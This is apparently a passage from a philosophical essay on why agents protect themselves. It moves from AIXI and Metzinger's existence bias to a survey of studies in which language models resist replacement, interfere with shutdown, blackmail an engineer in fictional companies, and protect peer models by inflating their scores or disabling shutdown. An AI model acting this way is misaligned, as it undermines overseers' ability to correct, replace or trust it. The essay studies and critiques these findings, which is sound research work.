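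So the planning claim is false of some possible planners, because the lever requires foresight but no self-representation. The claim is more plausible for planners whose survival depends on what happens to one object among many, as it does for people and most robots. Flexibility probably also makes a self-representation more useful. The known-environment version of AIXI copes with every threat only because it is defined as having a complete and accurate model of its world. A real agent has to learn about new dangers, and it can't learn from its own death. A pedestrian can learn that cars kill from what happens to other people, but only if she treats herself as vulnerable in the same way.

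To protect itself, each of these agents needs a model in which its continued operation makes a difference to something it values. That difference can be as small as the 0.7 trays by which the detour beats the corridor, and the agent doesn't have to feel it. The agent also doesn't have to experience or represent itself as bounded. AIXI has a fixed division between its actions and its observations, but Hutter put that division into the definition of the agent, and AIXI doesn't represent it.

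### Existence bias

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger thinks that people's attachment to life is very different from self-protection as a means to a goal. In his self-model theory, the brain builds a model of the whole person. People don't experience this model as a model, so they take its content to be what they are, although nobody has a self in the sense of an inner thing. In *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, Metzinger (2017) places what he calls "existence bias" at the bottom of this self-model. Because of this bias, people will do almost anything to prolong their lives, even when doing so is irrational.

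This is final self-preservation. The watering robot has no reason to avoid the cleaner once it has watered its last tray, but a person with nothing left to accomplish may still cling to life. Metzinger connects existence bias with the Buddhist idea of craving for existence (*bhava-taṇhā*), and asks what mechanism makes people identify with their self-models and keep protecting them. Drawing on Friston, he suggests the brain may predict its own continued existence and then act to make the prediction come true.

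Metzinger offers this as a question for research and doesn't show that the bias depends on the self-model. He also describes the bias as a biological imperative that became part of the nervous system over a very long time. That would fit the opposite order, where the drive to survive came first and the self-model later gave it something to protect.

Metzinger imagines a mind without existence bias. A superintelligence, far better than people at science and moral reasoning, shares the human wish to reduce suffering. It finds that conscious creatures suffer more than they realise, and it knows that no one can suffer from not existing. It concludes that non-existence would be in the best interest of all future self-conscious beings on Earth. People can't accept this conclusion because of their existence bias, but the superintelligence would end its own existence if it saw good reasons to, or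 no positive reason to continue. Metzinger offers the scenario to show that such a mind is conceivable, not as a prediction. It suggests that great intelligence and detailed self-understanding need not bring a desire to live.

However, a mind without existence bias could still be hard to switch off. By Omohundro's argument, the superintelligence would have a reason to keep running as long as it could reduce suffering and no other system could do so as well. Like the chess robot, it might resist anyone who tried to shut it down early, but it would not object to shutting down once the work was finished.

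## Self-preserving behaviour in language models

Unlike AIXI, language models can be run, so researchers can observe what they do when someone plans to replace them. A language model is a network that predicts text, one fragment at a time. It lacks the living body that Damasio thinks gives rise to concern, but it can write the lines of a character that wants to continue existing, and it can carry out that character's plans if it has access to software tools.

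### What there is to preserve

A person's body, memories and character normally end at about the same time, but their nearest equivalents in a language model can end separately, as in Parfit's cases of copying and division.

| Candidate | What it is | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers set by training, stored in a file | Deleting every copy of the file |
| Running instance | One process that uses the weights to produce text | Stopping the process |
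| Conversation | The text so far, which the model processes before adding to it | Closing the conversation for good |
| Persona | A character with fairly stable traits, such as Claude | Retraining that produces a different character |
| Lineage | Successive versions of a product | Ending the product without a successor |

Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that Anthropic tells its Claude models it will try to preserve their weights after it stops offering them. A model that protected only its weights would have little reason to resist this kind of retirement, but one that protected a conversation would lose what it was protecting whenever the user left.

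In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) attribute goals mainly to the persona, an idea they trace to earlier writers, including Shanahan and colleagues (2023). A network first learns to predict human writing. To predict what people in a story will do next, it has to model their beliefs and aims. Later training refines one such character, the Assistant, which answers users. On this account the network is something like an author, who can write a character terrified of death without personally fearing it.

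Some odd behaviour fits this account. A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's reply with words about hiding a secret goal, the model continued by saying the goal was to make paperclips, a common goal of rogue AI systems in stories. Marks and colleagues think it extremely implausible that Claude's later training encouraged that goal.

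Marks and colleagues are less sure that *all* the goals belong to the persona. The network might have aims of its own and play the Assistant to serve them, or it might have no aims, like an operating system that runs a simulation. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a *user's* message about a coin toss. The user would give the Assistant a harmless probability problem if the coin landed heads, and ask for help poisoning a city's water if it landed tails. The model continued with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across many versions of the test, the network as it was before the later training mostly favoured neither side. So the Assistant's preferences can affect text that the Assistant isn't supposed to be writing, though Marks and colleagues don't think such results settle the question.

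Asking models what they are doesn't settle the question either. *Incoherent AI identities can also be stable* extends an experiment from *The Artificial Self*, in which models strongly disliked the one self-contradictory identity they were offered. The new experiment gave five models a description of what they were, such as their weights, a single conversation, all their running instances, or a character. Some descriptions were deliberately contradictory. Each model then rated, on a five-point scale, how much it would like to switch to each of seven identities.

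Across 4,200 trials, every coherent identity had a higher average rating than its contradictory version. But when a model had already been assigned a contradictory identity, it rated that identity highest in 36 of 48 set-ups. GPT-4o and Grok 4.3 accounted for most of this effect because they preferred their assigned identity every time. GPT-5.2 rated a bare description of itself as an AI assistant highest. The ratings suggest that models have some preferences about identity, but that a paragraph of instructions can change what a model describes as itself. Researchers therefore can't assume that a model resisting "its" replacement is protecting the same thing in every test.

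### The same upgrade judged from both sides

A model may resist replacement because staying in operation helps it do its task, because it imitates characters in human writing, because it has learned a representation of itself and acts to protect the thing represented, or because the test pushes it to resist. More than one of these can be true at once.

Asking a model whether it wants to survive is a poor way to choose between explanations of self-preserving behaviour. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) found that training a model with feedback based on a single principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity", made it much less likely to state a desire for survival. They said that they were measuring statements and didn't assume that the models had desires. A model could learn to stop making such statements and still act as before.

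Migliarini, Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model's advice on replacing an AI system changes with the role it is given. They wrote 1,000 scenarios in which a company considers replacing one AI system with another that scores up to five percentage points higher on average. Each model judged every scenario twice, once as the current system and once as the proposed successor. The "self-preservation rate" is the share of scenarios in which a model recommended keeping the current system when it played that system but recommended replacing it when it played the successor. A consistent model would score zero, however large an improvement it required to recommend switching.

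Among 23 models, the median rate was about 42 per cent. Five models exceeded 60 per cent. Grok 4 Fast had the highest rate, at 77.7 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, at 3.7 per cent. Models playing the old system often brought up switching costs and operational risks that the scenario hadn't mentioned, but they dismissed the same costs when they played the successor.

The rates depended heavily on wording and on whether a model reasoned at length before answering, as two versions of the model Qwen3-30B show.

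| Added to the instructions | Rate without extended reasoning | Rate with extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.6% | 33.2% |
| The answers will be compared with a competitor's | 81.4% | 38.9% |
| The successor is a fine-tuned version of the old model | 67.9% | 16.7% |
| This is an evaluation | 78.7% | 19.7% |
| The model should accept replacement | 32.1% | 3.2% |

Migliarini and colleagues conclude that models resist a break in identity and resist less when the successor continues them. This resembles the behaviour of an agent that protects Parfit's Relation R, for which a sufficiently similar successor can be enough. But the reasoning version's results had a standard deviation of 14.9 points between runs, so its 16.5-point drop is weaker evidence than it looks. People are also more willing to approve a minor software update than a new supplier, without thinking of the software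 as themselves.

A further test used models' real names and published scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by Gemini 3 Pro 89 per cent of the time, but accepted replacement by Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 27 per cent of the time. The difference could reflect attachment to a lineage or imitation of how companies write about their own products. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted almost any replacement, including some with lower scores, so its low rate in the main test may partly reflect deference.

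Migliarini and colleagues also asked models to judge as neutral outsiders. When the successor was only slightly better, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b mostly favoured keeping the old system, as it did when it was cast as the old system. Reversals were most common at these small differences, so much of the inconsistency seems to come from the successor's role. In that role, the model argued for its own installation on evidence that hadn't persuaded it as an outsider. Because a system not yet in use has no position to preserve, this part of the effect looks more like a debater arguing for whichever side she is given. When the successor was clearly better, the outsider favoured switching, so any resistance the model still showed as the old system is better evidence of a bias toward self-preservation.

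The results fit poorly with the theory that models preserve themselves only as a means to completing a task, although Migliarini and colleagues present them as a test of that theory. The seedling robot stopped protecting itself when an equally good spare could take over. A model that preserved itself only to get its task done should be even less likely to resist replacement by a better model, unless it had goals that the successor didn't share.

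### Shutdown tests and unclear instructions

In 2025, Palisade Research tested whether models would let themselves be shut down before they had finished a task. *Existential Indifference* (Mao, 2026) reports that the researchers ran more than 100,000 trials with 13 models. Several models interfered with the shutdown to complete the task, in up to 97 per cent of trials, even when explicitly told not to.

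Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda replied that conflicting instructions might explain why a model interferes with its shutdown. A model told both to finish a task and to allow a shutdown that would prevent it from finishing has to disobey one instruction. If it finishes the task, it may have misjudged which instruction had priority, and it need not care about staying on. An explicit instruction not to interfere makes this explanation less convincing, but it could still hold if the model treats the task as more important.

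In a separate series of experiments, researchers placed models in fictional companies that were about to replace them, and some models threatened to reveal an engineer's affair. Kahn reports that researchers at Google DeepMind traced much of this kind of behaviour to instructions that stressed the importance of the model's goal. When they left out that language, which businesses almost never include in their instructions to models, the risk of sabotage or scheming for self-preservation fell to almost nothing.

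This finding supports two of the explanations. The tests evidently encouraged the behaviour, so they are a poor guide to how often it happens in ordinary use. But a planner that protects itself to achieve a goal would also do so more when the goal seemed more important. Researchers could separate the explanations by threatening shutdown after the task was complete. The instructions would no longer conflict, and staying on would no longer help with the task, so any remaining resistance would need another explanation.

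### Learning from stories about AI

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) studied why Claude 4 models resorted to blackmail in these fictional companies. They considered whether later training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, or whether it had failed to cover such situations, so that the model fell back on what it had learned from human writing. They favour the second explanation, because most of Claude's safety training at the time consisted of ordinary conversations without tools, and because further training of the kind that might have rewarded the misbehaviour actually reduced it.

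In their view, the model treats the test as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it the way such stories usually go. In a related test of sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This is what one would expect if the name Claude evoked the character shaped by safety training. Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on documents about how Claude should behave and fictional stories about admirable AI systems. The model's rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail.

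Anthropic stated the conclusion more strongly in public, saying that the original source of the behaviour was internet text portraying AI as evil and "interested in self-preservation" (Euronews, 2026). The experiment with good stories doesn't establish this, because a remedy can work without reversing the original cause. Marks and colleagues cite more direct evidence from Tice and colleagues, who added descriptions of badly behaved AI to a model's initial training text and got a worse-behaved assistant. This shows that such text can make an assistant behave worse, but not how much of Claude's behaviour it explains.

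Self-preserving behaviour can also involve both imitation and means-to-an-end reasoning. Kutasov and colleagues quote the reasoning of a model that chose blackmail. The model, whose goal was to serve American interests, wrote that decommissioning "would end my ability to do so". Omohundro's chess robot would reason in the same way. But a network trained on many stories about calculating machines can write the same argument for a character. The written reasoning alone doesn't show whether the model was working towards a goal or imitating a character.

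The distinction affects whether the behaviour is self-preservation. By definition, self-preserving behaviour occurs *because* it tends to keep the system going. If a network produces a threat only because threats usually come next in such stories, the threat may keep the system running, but that isn't why it occurred. The definition does apply if the network computes which action would prevent the shutdown and produces it for that reason, even if it learned to do so by modelling fictional characters.

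The remaining explanation is that the model has a learned representation of itself. Migliarini and colleagues changed only the model's role and got the opposite recommendation, so something in the model must register which system it is playing. Like the warehouse controller with a shared map, the model has to identify which of several systems is its own. The instructions usually specify this, so the self-representation may contain little more than a label marking one system as itself.

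Marks and colleagues also describe research by Lu and colleagues, who found a direction in networks' internal activity that tracks how much a model is acting as an AI assistant. Pushing the activity the opposite way made models respond as if they had forgotten that they were assistants. The direction already exists before assistant training, when it appears to represent helpful human characters, so it is unclear whether it later represents the system itself or only a character. The claim about the blazer raises the same question, because it is false of the system that produced it but could be true of a fictional character.

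*When Personas Become Self-Relevant* (2026), one person's project for a three-day research sprint, linked a model's reactions to threats with how it relates to its persona. The researcher compared the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B, the only model tested, when it was instructed to be attached to its persona and when it was instructed to be detached from it. The difference defined a direction, and the study measured how far 43 threats, such as shutdown or replacement, shifted this activity along that direction.

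The average movement was 1.533 without special instructions and 0.790 with the detachment instructions. This is some evidence that the relation to the persona matters, but the researcher had derived the direction from the same contrast between attachment and detachment, so part of the difference may come from how the direction was derived. The study measured internal activity, not attempts to avoid shutdown. Retraining the model for detachment, instead of instructing it, also reduced the reaction, but general training against self-preservation reduced it more.

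### Protecting another model, or a colleague

"Self-preservation" is too narrow a name for what language models do, because they sometimes protect other models too. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) found this behaviour in all eight models they tested. Each model had to assess another AI system or manage the files containing that system's weights, and doing the job faithfully would lead to the other system's shutdown. Nobody told the model to prevent this. Some models raised the other system's marks or interfered with the shutdown. Gemini 3 Flash interfered in 99.7 per cent of trials when its records described a good working relationship with the other system. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to refuse openly and call the shutdown unethical.

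Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that the instructions didn't stress the importance of the task, so the finding about goal-stressing language doesn't obviously explain these results. Nor is it obvious that the models protected the other system in order to complete the task, since they protected it by doing the task badly.

*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication with five models, confirmed that models protect other AI systems and do so more after good cooperation, though the rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points. The replicators then replaced the other AI system with a human employee who would lose their job after a low mark. Across four models, protection of the employee did not differ significantly from protection of the AI. This makes it less plausible that the self has grown to include the other system, as Dennett's hermit crab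 extends its boundary to a shell.

With 50 trials per condition, the study could have missed a modest difference. But if the result holds, these models have no special loyalty to other AIs. An extended self would then have to include the human colleague too, and it would explain little more than a general reluctance to harm anyone in the scenario. Potter and colleagues list several possible explanations, including an overextended idea of harm from safety training, role-play, patterns in training text and a real motive to preserve. In human writing, people often protect colleagues they have worked well with, so imitation would also explain why the history of cooperation matters.

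Models' self-preserving behaviour also changes when another system is involved. Kahn reports that Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in 31 per cent of trials when its context mentioned a peer and in 1 per cent when it didn't. Yang, in *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, found larger increases, from 1 to 43 per cent for GPT-4o and from 2 to 83 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. A fixed drive for self-preservation wouldn't predict such a change. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash wrote that its peer would "lose its partner" if Gemini were shut down, presenting its own survival as a way to help another system. This stated reason may not be the real cause, but the rates show that self-preservation in these models can depend on who else is in the scenario.

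### Thinning the self-model

Mao proposes building AI systems that are indifferent to their own existence. The design borrows features that Mao attributes to suicidal states of mind, including a thin self-model and little concern for the future, while leaving out the suffering. Mao defines existential indifference by comparing two states of the world, *s* and *s′*, that differ only in whether the agent is operating:

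*U*(*s*) − *U*(*s′*) = *G*(*s*) − *G*(*s′*)

Here *U* is how much the agent values a state, and *G* is how well that state serves the agent's goal. The agent values being on only to the extent that it helps achieve the goal.

The robot that waters seedlings already meets this definition. With a spare available, it took the corridor, because nine watered trays are better than seven. Suppose it also valued being on at the end of its shift as much as ten watered trays. The corridor carries a 30 per cent risk of shutdown, so it would be worth 9 + 7 = 16, while the safe detour would be worth 7 + 10 = 17. The robot would take the detour, accepting two fewer watered trays in order to stay on. Existential indifference removes those ten points, which represent final self-preservation, but not the robot's reason to avoid the cleaner when there is no spare.

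Mao accepts part of this, saying that an indifferent system may correctly judge that its own operation serves the goal better than an available replacement would, and act accordingly. Yet Mao also claims to block self-preservation as a means to a goal by preventing the system from reasoning about its own existence as something that can vary. These positions are hard to combine, since a system can't compare itself with a replacement without considering what would happen if it were gone. The restriction might not work anyway, because the version of AIXI that knows its environment avoids death without representing itself. Similarly, the robot needs only to predict that the trays will stay dry if someone presses a certain switch.

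The evidence that training can produce indifference is also limited. Mao trained a model on 500 invented examples and found that its writing changed on all five measures of an accepting attitude to endings. Mao didn't test whether the model would let someone shut it down, and acknowledges that a system could learn to sound indifferent while still preferring to continue. Marks and colleagues similarly worry that training an assistant to deny having emotions may teach the network to play a less honest character, one that has emotions and lies about them.

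Kutasov and colleagues reduced blackmail by giving the model a more detailed character. Some of their stories described an AI's inner life, including how it set boundaries and stayed calm in difficult conversations. Training on examples in which the model declined to misbehave cut misconduct across three tests only from 22 to 15 per cent, whereas examples that also explained the model's values cut it to about 3 per cent. These results suggest that the content of a self-model matters more than its size, at least for behaviour learned from stories.

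An agent that protects itself only as a means to its goal needs a different remedy, such as a backup that can take over its work.
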